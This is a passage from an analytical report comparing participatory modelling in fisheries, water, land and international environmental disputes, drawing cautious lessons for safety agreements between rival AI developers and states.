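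The evidence that the oyster model influenced the outcome is stronger. Without it, the members could hardly have compared 100 options over 25 years, or seen how much more they could gain by combining several of them. Allison Colden, a scientist in the group from an environmental organisation, thought the model put "all options on a level playing field", but she also praised the facilitators. J.D. Buchanan, a waterman, credited people's willingness to listen and compromise. UMCES's *OysterFutures stakeholders reach consensus* attributes the trust within the group to the whole process, including the repeated meetings, the mix of members and the facilitators.

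None of these projects had a comparison group that held the same meetings without a model. In the Nijmegen student experiment, model building had no measurable advantage over ordinary meetings. Most likely, the results in the fisheries cases came mainly from the negotiation, and a model became useful once people were ready to compare specific options.

### What the successes shared

The projects that got furthest usually had a regulator waiting for the result. The oyster group knew from its first meeting who would receive its recommendations, and the tuna commission had asked for advice on swordfish. Official deadlines also kept the swordfish and western Baltic herring projects on schedule. But a regulator's interest doesn't guarantee a decision. The European Commission had asked for a herring plan, and support for the project in Thailand ended when one man changed jobs.

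Maryland's 75% rule probably helped because each side knew from the start that it would need some of its opponents' votes. The Thai villagers had no such rule and settled the size of their reserve by bargaining after a confrontation. The villagers and the oyster group wrote their own options, while the tuna commission's scientists outlined the options for swordfish. Nearly all the projects held repeated meetings, including the langoustine project, where they came too late to save the modelling. It isn't possible to say which of these features mattered, because there are so few cases and several are known mainly from the people who ran them.

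Rival AI companies in the United States and China have no common regulator to receive their recommendations. The swordfish case is the closest match, because its parties were states that chose a measure covering every fleet. But a boat at sea during a closed season is easier to detect than secret AI training.

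## Water and land disputes

Water disputes are a harder test of joint modelling than many fisheries. Boats that share a stock can all hurt one another, but farmers at the top of a stream can take what they need, and those below can do little in return. This imbalance makes water disputes relevant to an AI race in which one party is clearly ahead. Land disputes can be just as lopsided, especially when one of the parties is the state.

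### A stream in Bhutan

About 1,200 people live in Lingmuteychu, a mountain watershed in west-central Bhutan. Its stream starts as a spring in a rock face and gets no snowmelt. In June and July, everyone wants water at the same time to transplant rice. By custom, Limbukha, the highest village, releases water to the villages below on the tenth day of the fifth lunar month, which is late for their rice. The villages had fought over this for generations, according to CPWF's *Learning to Share Water in the Highlands of Bhutan*, an account by the international research programme that funded the project. The conflict grew worse when Limbukha began growing potatoes as a second crop, and years of court cases had not resolved it.

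In 2003, researchers from a local agricultural research centre invited farmers from upstream Limbukha and downstream Dompola to play a game about crops, water, money and labour. People from the two villages barely spoke to each other, so just getting them into one room was difficult. They played the game three ways: consulting only their own village, consulting both villages, and swapping upstream and downstream roles. Barnaud, Promburom and colleagues, in *Companion Modelling for Collective Learning & Action in Water Management*, compare this project with two similar ones in Thailand.

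Afterwards the players talked at length about exchanging labour, which the game had left out, and avoided the subject of water. Labour may have been an indirect way of discussing water, since a downstream village can offer it in return. The game also showed that the old rules left some water unused. Upstream players who shared their water used less of it and earned as much as before. The researchers had based the crop figures on trials on real farms, so this result probably didn't come only from the game's design. If Limbukha lost so little by sharing, the dispute was largely due to misperception.

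Even so, the agreement didn't hold at first. The two villages had decided that Limbukha would release water five days earlier. Limbukha's farmers acknowledged that the villages had settled the matter, but they refused to release the water early because nobody had signed a legal agreement.

In May 2005 the researchers ran a second, simpler game for all seven villages, in which players managed only water. It ended with a signed agreement to set up a watershed management committee. By December the committee had bylaws, village representatives and a first work plan. CPWF reports that the committee then oversaw spring protection, repairs to an abandoned irrigation channel and the building of ponds in each village, and that five more villages joined later.

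Gurung, Bousquet and Trébuil conclude in *Companion modeling, conflict resolution, and institution building* (2006) that the method helped resolve the conflict. However, they ran the project themselves, and neither Barnaud and colleagues nor the funder reports measurements of water flows or harvests in the lower villages. The timing was also unusually good, because Bhutan's government was preparing to hand water management to local users and had already picked Lingmuteychu as a pilot site for a network of water users' groups. Some sort of committee might have formed without the games, which probably helped most by getting Limbukha to accept it.

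### A rule that broke inside the game

At Mae Hae, in the hills of northern Thailand, farmers from several Hmong and Karen villages played a similar game after a long drought. In the first rounds, upstream players took the water and crops failed downstream. The group then decided that everyone should plant less, but nothing changed because nobody had said how much less. The players then set a limit of three plots per farmer, which solved the shortage.

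When vegetable prices then stayed high for a while, players planted more than three plots, and the shortage came back. They had made the rule themselves and had just seen it work, so ignorance doesn't explain why they broke it. Every extra plot at Mae Hae earned money, whereas an upstream farmer at Lingmuteychu could share water and lose almost nothing.

Outside the game, participants and local officials all said they wanted collective action, but they hadn't introduced the rule by March 2006, when Barnaud and colleagues presented their comparison. Some participants said rich farmers might not agree to it.

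### Numbers and conflict on the Kat River

South Africa's National Water Act of 1998 opened local water management to people whom apartheid had excluded. In the Kat River valley, home to nearly 50,000 people, a white irrigation board became an association with members from every racial group. It inherited a dispute over a dam finished in 1969. Farmers in the middle of the valley paid an annual fee for the dam's water and could irrigate only a fixed area. Farmers lower down had opted out, expecting there would always be enough water, so they paid no fee and could irrigate as much land as they liked. In the upper valley, which had been part of the nominally independent state of Ciskei, irrigation systems had fallen into disrepair.

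*Local water governance in South Africa*, by Farolfi, Gumede and colleagues, describes how French modellers and social researchers from Rhodes University worked with the association from October 2004 to March 2007. The modellers built an agent-based model called KatAWARE and presented it at a series of workshops. The same few members did all the talking, while others didn't follow the model or didn't dare to contradict anyone.

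A role-playing game based on the model worked much better. Its players ran citrus farms, small irrigation schemes and villages around a dam, and each had to say what they needed at simulated meetings of the association. But the game's success made the researchers doubt their earlier work. If most people only understood the model after playing the game, the group's apparent agreement that the model was accurate had come mainly from its dominant members.

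In October 2006 the team ran the simulation at a workshop. Many people still found it too complex, and most thought its purpose was to prescribe what the valley should do. Farolfi and colleagues quote an evaluator who called it a "tool to tell" when it should have been a "tool to test". They attribute this to the model looking too realistic. The modellers had planned a simpler version, but the software for it wasn't ready in time.

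The team then changed its approach. The social researchers met different groups of water users separately and helped them settle on four scenarios, one of which was to change nothing. The modellers ran these in the laboratory and presented the results with maps and simple symbols. In March 2007 the members, working in two groups, favoured a moderate increase in irrigated land in every part of the valley. Farolfi and colleagues call this a general consensus in one passage and a choice of two different scenarios in another, so the agreement was probably loose.

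There was hardly any conflict while people discussed their visions for the valley, but it broke out when the model showed how many cubic metres of water each group would get. Farmers who had always paid for the dam wanted to keep their priority, and those downstream wanted equally secure supplies. Small farmers and villagers stayed out of this argument because either scenario gave them enough water. They lacked taps, storage and pipes. The small farmers said they could see the water flowing past but couldn't use it when they needed it.

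Farolfi and colleagues see this conflict as progress because many earlier South African projects had only collected people's visions. That seems right, and any group that stops at a causal diagram risks missing this kind of conflict, because the diagram has no quantities to argue over.

The project did not produce an adopted plan, though the Rhodes team included the members' proposals in a first draft. The association would eventually have to submit a plan to the national water department, but officials from the department and the municipality had attended very few of the workshops, despite repeated invitations. Rhodes University's *Kat River Valley* reports that the project's work with the association ended in March 2007, while the researchers were still assembling as much of the plan as they could. Several other projects had also worked with people in the valley since 1994, so it is hard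 to say how much of what those people learned came from the modelling.

### Fields and herds in Senegal

In the late 1990s, farming was spreading around Ross Béthio, in the Senegal River delta, and herders were running out of room for their animals. CIRAD (2024) describes this as a threatened conflict over land. National reforms had just given the local authority new powers over its territory. Its elected council drew up its own land-use rules in less than a year, with help from researchers and development staff, according to *TerriStories®, a serious game to improve long-term autonomous management of natural resources* (d'Aquino, 2023). D'Aquino helped develop the method. The rules became the first of Senegal's land-use plans, known as POAS from their French initials.

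KatAWARE's modellers built a model and then had to explain it. In Senegal, D'Aquino, Le Page and colleagues tried to leave nearly all of the design to the participants (*Using Self-Designed Role-Playing Games and a Multi-Agent System*, 2003). At one workshop, farmers scored each type of soil for different uses. Clay got 10 for rice and 1 for gardening, while sandy soil got 0 for rice and 9 for gardening. People also scored places for grazing in each season. Irrigated fields were closed to animals while crops were growing, but scored 9 after the harvest. Farmers and herders could therefore use some of the same land at different times of year, which they might have missed if they had started by dividing it. When someone's needs went unmet during a year of the game, the players marked this with a "sanction" figurine.

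The participants came from several ethnic groups with different languages and very different ideas about the land, so they mixed their own terms with technical ones. D'Aquino and colleagues admit that the resulting classification wasn't coherent, but it identified the features of each place that mattered to the people who used that place, which was all the players needed. The workshops' decisions were already in force two years after the first workshop.

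In 2004, Senegal's Council of Ministers recognised the approach, and the president asked for it to be extended nationwide. The Senegalese research organisation IPAR (2025) still describes such a plan as a local agreement negotiated by the people who use the land. d'Aquino reports that the effects at Ross Béthio were still visible more than twenty years later.

Other Senegalese sources are less favourable. *Les conventions locales pour la gestion des ressources naturelles au Sénégal* (2011), an article based on the Ross Béthio experience, describes local agreements as fashionable but still little used. Negos-GRN (2023), a policy note based on a plan in another rural district, criticises the spread of land-use plans along the Senegal valley without a critical, objective evaluation of their contribution. It recommends that organisers respond to local needs for regulation instead of following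 a standard procedure. If people accepted the first plan because they had designed it themselves, people elsewhere may not accept a copy introduced by the government. It is also unclear whether the plans reduced clashes between farmers and herders.

### A park boundary in Thailand

Unlike the council at Ross Béthio, two villages of the Mien ethnic minority in Nan province, in the highlands of northern Thailand, had no power to adopt their own rules. The boundary of a new national park was about to be drawn next to them, and Thai law allowed only tourism inside a park. The poorest villagers, who had little or no land, lived partly on bamboo shoots, mushrooms and palm fruit from the forest. Without these they would have to look for work in town. Other families mainly feared losing farmland. The richest, who included many of the village leaders, didn't feel threatened. The rangers tended to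 see highland minorities as destroyers of the forest.

*Spatial representations are not neutral* (Barnaud, Le Page and colleagues, 2013) describes how researchers tried to prepare both sides before bringing them together. They interviewed about 30 farmers, village leaders, foresters and rangers over four months. They then held workshops for villagers only and, two months later, one for foresters and rangers. The two groups met together four months later.

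At the joint workshop, the players used a board that showed no real place, in the hope of keeping the boundary dispute at a distance. They could mark a park boundary with removable sticks, and the park officers laid theirs down without consulting the villagers. Later, people discussed their different concerns quite openly until somebody pointed at the board and the boundary came up again. A village leader said it was pointless to discuss anything else until they had settled the boundary, and the talks stalled.

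The next day the researchers asked everybody to imagine a shared forest with no boundary, and simulated what would happen to it under three sets of rules. In the model, each patch of forest holds up to three units of wild products. If gatherers leave one unit, the patch has three again the next year; if they take everything, it has only one. Restraint therefore yields two units a year, and taking everything soon yields one. These are the averages of 30 runs for the poorest households after ten years, in baht:

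| Rules in the simulation | Cash | Income from forest products |
|---|---|---|
| Gather without limit, no clearing of forest | −413 | 7,460 |
| Always leave some, no clearing of forest | 16,093 | 15,100 |
| Always leave some, clearing continues | −10,640 | 6,880 |

The richest households did best in the third scenario, where they had about a third more cash than in the others. So on deforestation, the poor villagers had more in common with the park than with their wealthier neighbours. The participants agreed on three aims: gathering sustainably, limiting deforestation and preventing forest fires. At the researchers' suggestion, they all signed a memorandum.

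When Barnaud and colleagues showed graphs of income and forest cover instead of a map, the discussion moved on to rules that could suit both sides. They explain the change with an old example from negotiation theory, in which two sisters quarrel over an apple. The sisters could cut it in half, but one wants the flesh for cooking and the other wants the seeds for planting. The researchers suspect that even an unrealistic map encourages people to divide the land, because it clearly shows who gets which piece.

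The simulations' comparison favoured restraint, though. They compared a scenario in which nobody has to leave products behind with one in which everyone leaves some. None of the three scenarios showed the effect of the main temptation, which is for a single household to take what its neighbours have left. The wealthier villagers also had a tactical reason to sign, because they wanted better relations with the rangers before negotiating the exact boundary. The memorandum left that boundary open, and the park's chief could still decide it alone. Gajaseni, Le Page and colleagues (2010) report better mutual understanding and communication in Nan in *Companion modelling for integrated renewable resource management*. Neither paper reports that the park changed its boundary or its rules.

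### Twelve people who couldn't persuade a village

Mae Salaep, an Akha village of about 590 people in northern Thailand, is the best-documented failure. *Rethinking participatory action research in renewable resource management* describes how van Paassen, Barnaud and Patamadit went back in 2007 to find out why a project that participants liked had led to no collective action. Barnaud had worked on the project herself, which gave her a strong reason to judge it favorably.

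Companion modellers had chosen the village partly for convenience, because they wanted to test their method in Asia and a doctoral researcher had already studied the soil there. They began with erosion, but the farmers said they already knew how to deal with it. The farmers wanted to plant more tea and lychee, and they needed credit and water to do so. The researchers therefore focused the second round of modelling on credit and the third on water.

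In the credit round, rich and poor farmers agreed that longer repayment periods would let more families invest in tea and lychee. But someone soon pointed out that other villages had already made the same proposal to higher authorities, and the group concluded that there was no point in pursuing it.

Water was more divisive. Under the local rule, a farmer who had laid pipes in a stream could stop anyone else from taking water upstream of them. Only a minority of fairly well-off farmers could irrigate. When 12 villagers played the researchers' game in 2005, the wealthiest players rushed to buy pipes and shut the others out, as they had in real life, but in the discussion that followed, the villagers blamed a lack of water and nobody criticised the rule.

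The village's representative on the sub-district administration, which paid for local infrastructure, proposed one large reservoir. Others feared that only a few people would benefit but didn't dare to say so. Barnaud and colleagues recount that the facilitator waited, asked for other ideas and called a vote. Everyone voted for a plan from a Christian leader in the village to build several small dams, each shared by a group of households. The plan indirectly challenged the old rule, because people who share a dam have to discuss who gets the water.

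Right after the workshop, participants said the most important thing had been learning about each other's situations and problems, even though they all lived in the same village. One poor farmer realised that she could borrow from relatives to invest in her land, not only to buy food in an emergency. Another suggested to his neighbours that they build a reservoir together. The poorer farmers gathered around the Christian leader and began to raise the water issue at working parties, at village meetings and after church. Previously they had discussed such things only with relatives and close friends.

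The debate lasted three weeks. While it was lively, the representative leaned towards the majority, but he went back to his own plan when it died down. Two years later, participants were still upset that they hadn't won over the rest of the village. They said their own discussions were unstructured and less convincing, and that they couldn't recreate the cooperative mood of the workshops. Van Paassen and colleagues conclude that people had to take part in the modelling themselves, not just hear the game described, to gain the same insight. The villagers thought the method took too much work to repeat without the researchers.

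Higher officials were even harder to reach. The president of the sub-district administration had spoken in favour of decentralisation at her office, but at the workshop she discouraged the villagers from deliberating and didn't want to get involved in negotiations over water. Van Paassen and colleagues explain that officials stood to lose control if they committed to a process with an uncertain outcome. The village's representative did draw up a water project in the end, his third, but nobody could say whether it reflected what the villagers wanted.

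People argued during the games, but in front of the computer simulations, according to the facilitator, they "just sat down like students". Several took the simulation results as a reason to go ahead with investments, although a change in prices or rainfall could easily have altered them.

Van Paassen and colleagues blame the method's underlying assumption that learning would lead to negotiation and then to decisions. As foreigners, the researchers didn't feel entitled to push for an agreement, so nobody did. The evaluation suggests recruiting better communicators, working with local facilitators who can stay longer, and choosing issues that a village has the authority to decide. In later projects, the modellers had a few farmers play the computer game on a screen in front of a community meeting, so more people could follow the argument.

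Twelve of 590 villagers is about one in 50. A workshop for AI companies would include a far smaller share of the relevant people.

### Whose model is it?

Critics of participatory modelling worry that it can make unequal participants look like equals. Because everyone is credited with the model, its conclusions seem to be shared by all. In the Kat valley, they may have reflected mostly the views of the few people who felt able to speak. At Mae Salaep, the man with influence over the budget made the first proposal. Barnaud and colleagues cite research suggesting that a group's first apparent consensus often reflects the interests of its most powerful members.

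This criticism goes back to a debate in systems thinking. In the older view, people disagree mainly because they see the world differently and don't talk enough, so dialogue should help. Critical systems thinkers replied in the 1990s that dialogue alone lets the strongest party impose its view, and that a facilitator who treats unequal parties identically helps the stronger one. The KatAWARE team included both camps. Its modellers tried to stay neutral, while its social researchers deliberately supported the weaker groups. Farolfi and colleagues judge that supporting the weaker groups was essential, given the differences in wealth and education in the valley.

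This means preparing weaker parties before they face stronger ones. The researchers in Nan first met separately with the villagers. At Mae Salaep they interviewed people individually and later held simulations for small groups of similar farmers, who could work out what they wanted before they had to defend it in public. CIRAD's *Simulation models and role playing games* describes a flooding project that used the same order, which it calls "separated then regrouped".

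Preparation clearly helps people to speak, but it doesn't give them anything to bargain with. The poorer farmers at Mae Salaep became organised and outspoken, won a vote and still didn't get their dams. Barnaud and colleagues had foreseen that the representative could reward some villagers and pass over others, so few would dare to oppose him. The park chief in Nan had even less need to compromise. The villagers' only real leverage there was the unspoken possibility that angry people might set fire to the forest.

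It is also difficult to decide when to involve those in power. If officials come too early, villagers may stop talking. At Mae Salaep the researchers waited until the villagers felt confident and asked for the officials to be involved, but the president still shut the discussion down. Barnaud and colleagues concluded that they should have found out at the start how willing the officials were to take part. If the officials had been completely unwilling, the researchers could have chosen a different problem.

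Preparing separately could likewise help smaller AI developers, poorer countries and the public say what they need from a safety agreement. Whether the leading companies listened would depend on what these groups could offer or withhold.

### Conditions and results

van Paassen and colleagues draw three conditions for success from earlier research. People must feel that the issue is urgent, that they depend on one another, and that they have the power to act. The table compares the six cases on these points, along with the power gap between the parties and what happened after the workshops. The ratings are rough.

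| Case | Mutual dependence | Urgency | Authority present | Power gap | Follow-through | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingmuteychu | One-sided, but sharing cost little | High every rice season | Yes, with a supportive national policy | Large | Signed agreement, committee, work plan | Implementation |
| Ross Béthio | High, as herds and crops compete for land | Rising | Yes, the elected council made the rules | Moderate | Rules in force within two years | Implementation |
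| Nan | Some, as the park needs villagers to protect the forest | High, with a boundary due | Yes, but free to decide alone | Very large | Memorandum, with the boundary left open | Agreement in the room |
| Kat River | High, through a shared dam | Moderate | Seldom | Large | Draft plan | Agreement in the room, provisional |
| Mae Hae | One-sided, and sharing cost money | High after a drought | Local officials observed | Large | None | Agreement in the room |
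| Mae Salaep | Low for farmers who had pipes | Faded after three weeks | Attended but resisted | Large | Three weeks of village debate | Agreement in the room, short-lived |

Large power gaps and urgency appear in both the successes and the failures. In the two cases that reached implementation, an authority wanted a local agreement and was ready to adopt one. In Nan, the authority had not offered to give anything up before the workshop. Six cases are too few to tell whether the modelling produced the agreements at Lingmuteychu and Ross Béthio or whether willing authorities would have reached them without it.

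## Models shared between rival states

A council in Senegal and a watershed committee in Bhutan could turn an agreement into rules that bound everybody. Sovereign states have no such body above them, and each can refuse a treaty or leave it later. According to *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* (Hordijk and Amann, 2007), the usual obstacle is that the costs of acting fall unevenly. Governments seldom ignore scientists' warnings, but they may accept that a policy is worthwhile and still be unable to agree on who should pay.

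States can reach three kinds of agreement. They agree on causes when they accept the same account of what produces the damage. They agree on allocation when they settle how much each will give up or receive. They agree on enforcement when they have a way they all trust to detect cheating and respond to it. A causal model deals directly with causes and can show what a given allocation would lead to, but enforcement mostly lies outside it.

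### Acid rain in Europe

Sulphur dioxide from power stations dissolves in cloud droplets and can fall as acid rain far from its source. In Europe the prevailing wind carries the pollution north-east, where soils and lakes are more sensitive to acid than in the south. Downwind countries therefore had a problem much like that of Bhutan's downstream villages.

In 1979, countries on both sides of the Iron Curtain signed a convention on cross-border air pollution. It required no cuts at first, but it set up joint monitoring, with centres in Oslo and Moscow. In 1985, many of the parties agreed to cut sulphur emissions to 30% below 1980 levels by 1993. They did this without an integrated model, as Hordijk (1991) notes in *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe*, so states can evidently reach a first agreement without one.

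The model they used for the next agreement was RAINS, short for Regional Acidification Information and Simulation. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute in Austria, began developing it in 1983. For sulphur, it worked in three steps:

1. *Emissions and costs.* From a country's energy use, the model calculated how much sulphur dioxide the country would emit and what it would cost to remove some of it.
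2. *Transport.* Using data on the weather, it estimated how much of each country's sulphur would land in each part of Europe.
3. *Damage.* It compared the acid reaching each area with the area's critical load, the amount that an ecosystem can absorb every year without long-term harm. Limestone soils neutralise a lot of acid and have high critical loads. Granite soils have low ones.

Users could enter a policy and see the resulting damage, or set a limit on the damage and have the computer find the cheapest way to meet it. An invented example shows why the second use mattered. Countries A and B each emit 100 units of sulphur. Half of A's emissions and a tenth of B's land on the same lakes. The lakes receive 60 units but can tolerate only 30. If both countries cut their emissions by half, the lakes get 25 + 5 = 30, and the total cut is 100 units. If A alone cuts 60 units, the lakes get 20 +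 10 = 30. If every unit costs the same to remove, cutting only A's emissions is 40% cheaper, but A pays for all of it.

Before the talks on a second sulphur protocol, negotiators had been planning a uniform cut of 60%. Selin (2013), in *Case Study*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reproduces figures for the options they considered:

| Option | Cut in emissions from 1980 | Cost per year (billion Deutschmarks) | Ecosystem area protected |
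|---|---|---|---|
| Plans that countries already had | 29% | 15 | 78% |
| Uniform 60% cut | 58% | 34 | 86% |
| Closing 60% of the gap to critical loads | 59% | 26 | 93% |
| Best available technology everywhere | 83% | 82 | 97% |
| The protocol as signed | 53% | 29 | 90% |

Closing the gap would have protected more land than the uniform cut and cost 8 billion marks a year less. But it required unequal cuts, which look unfair and can put some countries' industries at a disadvantage. Hordijk and Amann recall that the negotiators and their governments found this hard to accept, but that sample calculations gradually persuaded them. Thirty-three governments reached agreement in Oslo in 1994.

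According to Hordijk and Amann, the protocol followed one of the RAINS scenarios "with minor alterations". The changes look larger in Selin's table, where the protocol cost 3 billion marks a year more than the gap-closing option and left 10% of the ecosystem area unprotected instead of 7%. The most likely reason is that some governments wouldn't sign the cuts that the cheapest plan assigned to them. So the model shifted the bargaining from one equal percentage to a separate target for each country, but governments still negotiated those targets.

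It helped that RAINS was hard to dismiss as a rival's model. Its builders came from many countries, and scientific organisations in both East and West funded IIASA. Governments supplied their own data and went through it with the modellers in bilateral meetings. The negotiators also had results from two other models to compare. IVL, a Swedish environmental research institute, attributes some of the trust to the convention's scientific bodies, which let scientists hear the negotiators' open questions and answer them directly.

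The parties still argued. In the talks before 1985, some had stalled by citing scientific uncertainty. By 1994, Selin reports, they were debating modelling methods instead of basic questions about acid rain. Critical loads were uncertain too, and someone still had to decide how much land to leave unprotected, which couldn't be determined by measuring soil.

Hordijk and Amann report that Europe's sulphur dioxide emissions fell by more than 60% over about twenty years. This case therefore reaches the highest of the five outcome levels, a reduction in the danger itself, for which there is evidence in few cases from the other fields. The protocol doesn't explain the whole fall, though. In their graph, Hordijk and Amann attribute much of the avoided pollution to changes in the energy mix and energy technology, and only the rest to equipment that removes sulphur.

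Sulphur emissions were also easier to give up than a lead in AI would be. The share of fallen sulphur that came from domestic sources ranged from less than a tenth in some countries to over four-fifths in others. Countries with a high domestic share protected their own forests by cutting emissions, whatever their neighbours did. No country gained a lasting advantage over others by emitting the most.

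### Fees for mining the seabed

In the 1970s, states negotiating the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea had to decide who could mine metal-rich nodules on the deep ocean floor, beyond any country's waters. Developing countries wanted mining companies to pay an international authority. Industrial countries worried that high charges would stop the mines from opening. Because nobody had yet run a commercial mine there, neither side knew how much a mining company could afford to pay.

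Researchers at MIT had built a computer model of a hypothetical mining project, with its costs, revenue and rate of return. Delegates could use it to test a proposed fee, royalty or share of profits. The timing of a payment matters a great deal. If investors require a return of 15% a year, a company that pays $1 five years before its first revenue has to earn about $2 later to make up for it. A dollar taken from profits costs the company only a dollar, and the company owes nothing if the mine fails. Two sides arguing over the size of a fee can therefore both gain by delaying the payment.

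James Sebenius described in 1981 how the model helped the delegates settle the financial terms. The model did this by revealing new options, the fourth route from a shared model to restraint. This route worked on a question of allocation, even though the delegates had not built the model.

But in 1982 the United States refused to sign the convention. President Reagan's administration objected to how the new authority would make decisions, to limits on production and to rules requiring companies to share technology. A model of a mine's finances could do little to resolve these objections. The government had also changed during the talks, so most of the people who rejected the treaty were not those who had learned from the model. The United States later took an active part in talks that rewrote the mining rules to meet many of its objections. The resulting 1994 agreement dropped most of the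 detailed payment terms before any mine had made payments under them. The United States signed the agreement that July but never ratified it, and still hasn't joined the convention.

Official support depended on who was in office, as it did in the Thai razor clam project. A safety agreement between AI powers would have to last through several changes of government, and the delegates' successors would not automatically share their understanding of the model.

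### The dam on the Blue Nile

Ethiopia began building the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam in 2011. Egypt, which gets nearly all of its fresh water from the Nile, feared that the dam would reduce its supply. In 2015 Egypt, Ethiopia and Sudan signed a declaration of principles that provided for joint studies of the dam's effects downstream, and they hired consultants to carry them out.

The studies stalled in 2017 over the consultants' opening report, before producing any results. The three governments couldn't agree on the baseline, the conditions without the dam that the consultants would measure its effects against. A 1959 treaty divides the river's water between Egypt and Sudan, but Ethiopia never signed it and doesn't accept it.

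Suppose, in simplified numbers, that the treaty gives Egypt 55 units of water a year and Sudan 18, but Sudan uses only 14, so Egypt receives 59. The dam evens out the river's flow through the year, so Sudan can now use its full share and Egypt's supply falls to 55. Egypt has lost 4 units if the baseline is what each country used before the dam, but nothing if the baseline is the treaty. Ethiopia can reject both baselines, because each treats water that Ethiopia leaves in the river as already belonging to someone else.

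All three countries could accept the same equations for rain, evaporation and flow and still get different answers. They were disputing allocation through their choice of baseline, which looked like a technical assumption. In the acid rain talks, arguing about methods was progress because the parties had already accepted that they would have to cut emissions. On the Nile, a country that conceded the baseline would also concede much of its case on allocation.

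Delay also affected the three countries unequally. Ethiopia kept building while the studies were stalled, and it inaugurated the dam in September 2025 without a binding agreement on how to operate it.

Limits on AI would raise the same problem. Capping each state's computing power at its present level would preserve the leader's advantage, while setting the same cap for every state would make the leader give up the most. Modellers who treat current capacity as a neutral starting point therefore favour the leader.

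### Six claims on the mackerel

North-east Atlantic mackerel swim through the waters of several states, and each state sets its own quota. *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (Jonassen, 2026) lists six coastal states and territories with a claim to the stock: the European Union, the Faroe Islands, Greenland, Iceland, Norway and the United Kingdom. Russian vessels also fish it.

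All of them receive the same advice from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body. They have also repeatedly agreed to follow it, according to Saving Seafood. But WeAreAquaculture's *North East Atlantic mackerel stock at lowest level in 20 years* reports that catches have exceeded the advice in every year but one since 1998, and by an average of 33% over the last decade.

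The states disagree over how to divide the catch. If they all accept a total limit of 100 tonnes but each sets its own quota at the share it believes it deserves, the quotas can easily add up to 118 tonnes. Roughly this happened before the Faroe Islands, Iceland, Norway and the UK made a new deal in December 2025. According to World Fishing, they said the deal would cut the coastal states' fishing from almost 118% of the total limit to about 107.5%.

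| | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| ICES advice for 2025 | 576,958 |
| ICES advice for 2026 | 174,357 |
| Total limit for 2026 set by the four parties | 299,010 |
| The four parties' own quotas within that limit | about 237,600 |
| Expected total catch in 2026 | about 400,000 |
| ICES advice for 2027 | 352,938 |

ICES (2025) had recommended cutting the catch by 70% for 2026. It cited the stock's decline, a revised assessment of its condition, and the need for a lower catch to give the spawning fish an even chance of being above the critical level in 2027. Below that level, the stock's ability to reproduce suffers badly.

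In the UK Government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025), the four parties set a total limit 71% above this advice and took 79.45% of it for themselves. Their quotas alone were 36% higher than the catch ICES had recommended for the whole ocean. The disagreement over shares can't fully explain the excess, because the four also chose a total above the advice. Ian Gatt, who chairs a Scottish industry group, said the states had taken social and economic considerations into account (Strong, 2026, *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*).

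The EU, which was not part of the deal, set provisional limits for the first half of 2026 in line with the 70% cut, EUbusiness reported. The industry body Europêche complained to World Fishing that the deal excluded the EU even though it was following the science. Everybody else can catch the fish that EU boats leave in the water, so the EU is in the same position as the lab in the payoff table that paces while its rival races.

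The latest advice, from 30 September 2026, allows twice as much mackerel fishing in 2027 as ICES had recommended for 2026. Gatt thinks the improvement vindicates the states' choice of limit. In Havforskningsinstituttet's *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026), Are Salthaug, the scientist responsible for mackerel at Norway's Institute of Marine Research, attributes it to the states roughly halving their catch from the year before and a decent number of two-year-old fish joining the spawning stock. A good supply of young fish doesn't show that the states were right to exceed the advice. At 3.2 million tonnes, the stock is only just above the critical level, and there is a 33% risk that it will be below that level in 2028 even if everyone follows the advice.

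Although the advised catch doubled, Lecourrier.vn's *Maquereau : les scientifiques recommandent une baisse des captures de 11% dans l'Atlantique* (2026) presents the same advice as an 11% cut, apparently because 352,938 tonnes is less than the fleets were expected to catch in 2026. The states had still to negotiate their 2027 limit when ICES published its advice. If the four parties adopted the advice exactly, their shares, which apply through 2028, would give them about 280,400 tonnes and leave about 72,500 for the EU, Greenland and Russia together.

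Enforcement has improved faster than allocation. Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026) describes how the EU, the UK and Iceland closed their ports in June 2026 to Russian vessels carrying more mackerel than the agreed limit. From 2027 the UK will require electronic monitoring on boats that fish for mackerel and similar species in its waters. Such measures can help enforce quotas on boats, but they don't stop governments from setting those quotas too high.

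The dispute over how to divide the mackerel quota now extends to the shared science. The four parties want yearly reports on where the fish are, partly as a basis for the division. A survey that finds more fish in one country's waters therefore strengthens that country's claim, so each government has a reason unrelated to conservation to care about the result.

The four also asked ICES to test a long-term rule. When the spawning stock falls below a trigger level, fishing pressure would fall with it:

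*fishing pressure = target pressure × spawning stock ÷ trigger level*

With a stock of 3.2 million tonnes and a trigger of 4 million, for example, the fleets could fish at 80% of the target pressure. Agreeing on a formula in advance leaves less to argue about in a bad year, though the formula sets only the total catch, not how it is shared. More unusually, the four asked ICES to simulate catches that are always 10%, 20% or 30% above the advice. Including these excess catches makes sense because a model that assumed full compliance would have been wrong about this fishery in nearly every year since 1998.

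### Who built the models

None of these models came from a process like Gloucester's, in which the clients chose the variables. The table lists each model's origin alongside the three kinds of agreement.

| Case | Who built the model | Causes | Allocation | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid rain | An international institute, with governments' data | Agreed | Agreed, at some cost to efficiency | Joint monitoring from the start |
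| Seabed mining | University researchers | Largely agreed on a mine's finances | Fees settled, then the wider treaty refused by the United States | Never tested |
| Nile dam | Consultants hired by all three states | Broke down over the baseline | Not agreed | Not reached |
| Mackerel | An intergovernmental scientific body, with the states' surveys | Mostly agreed | Four of six parties | Growing, but each state sets its own quota |

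The successful models are therefore weak comparisons for participatory modelling, because outsiders built them. RAINS and the seabed model suggest that rivals will use an outsider's model if they trust it, but provide no evidence that building one together would have worked better. RAINS comes closest to joint work, because governments checked the data and asked for the scenarios. The learning in the acid rain talks came from using a model rather than building one.

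The failures apply to AI better than the successes do. The mackerel states already had a common view of the stock, which is the most that joint modelling could have given them. Their experience is strong evidence that states can agree on causes for decades without restraining themselves. They might still have done better with a model that included shares and cheating from the beginning, but nobody has tested that.

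The Nile studies are more awkward for supporters of joint modelling. Of the four, they were the most firmly under the parties' shared control, which let any one government stop the work. IIASA could keep improving RAINS without every government approving its assumptions first. It also had eleven years between starting the work and the Oslo protocol. AI companies and governments could not wait that long for a model of a race whose leading systems change every few months.

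## Maps, games and expert exercises on the AI race

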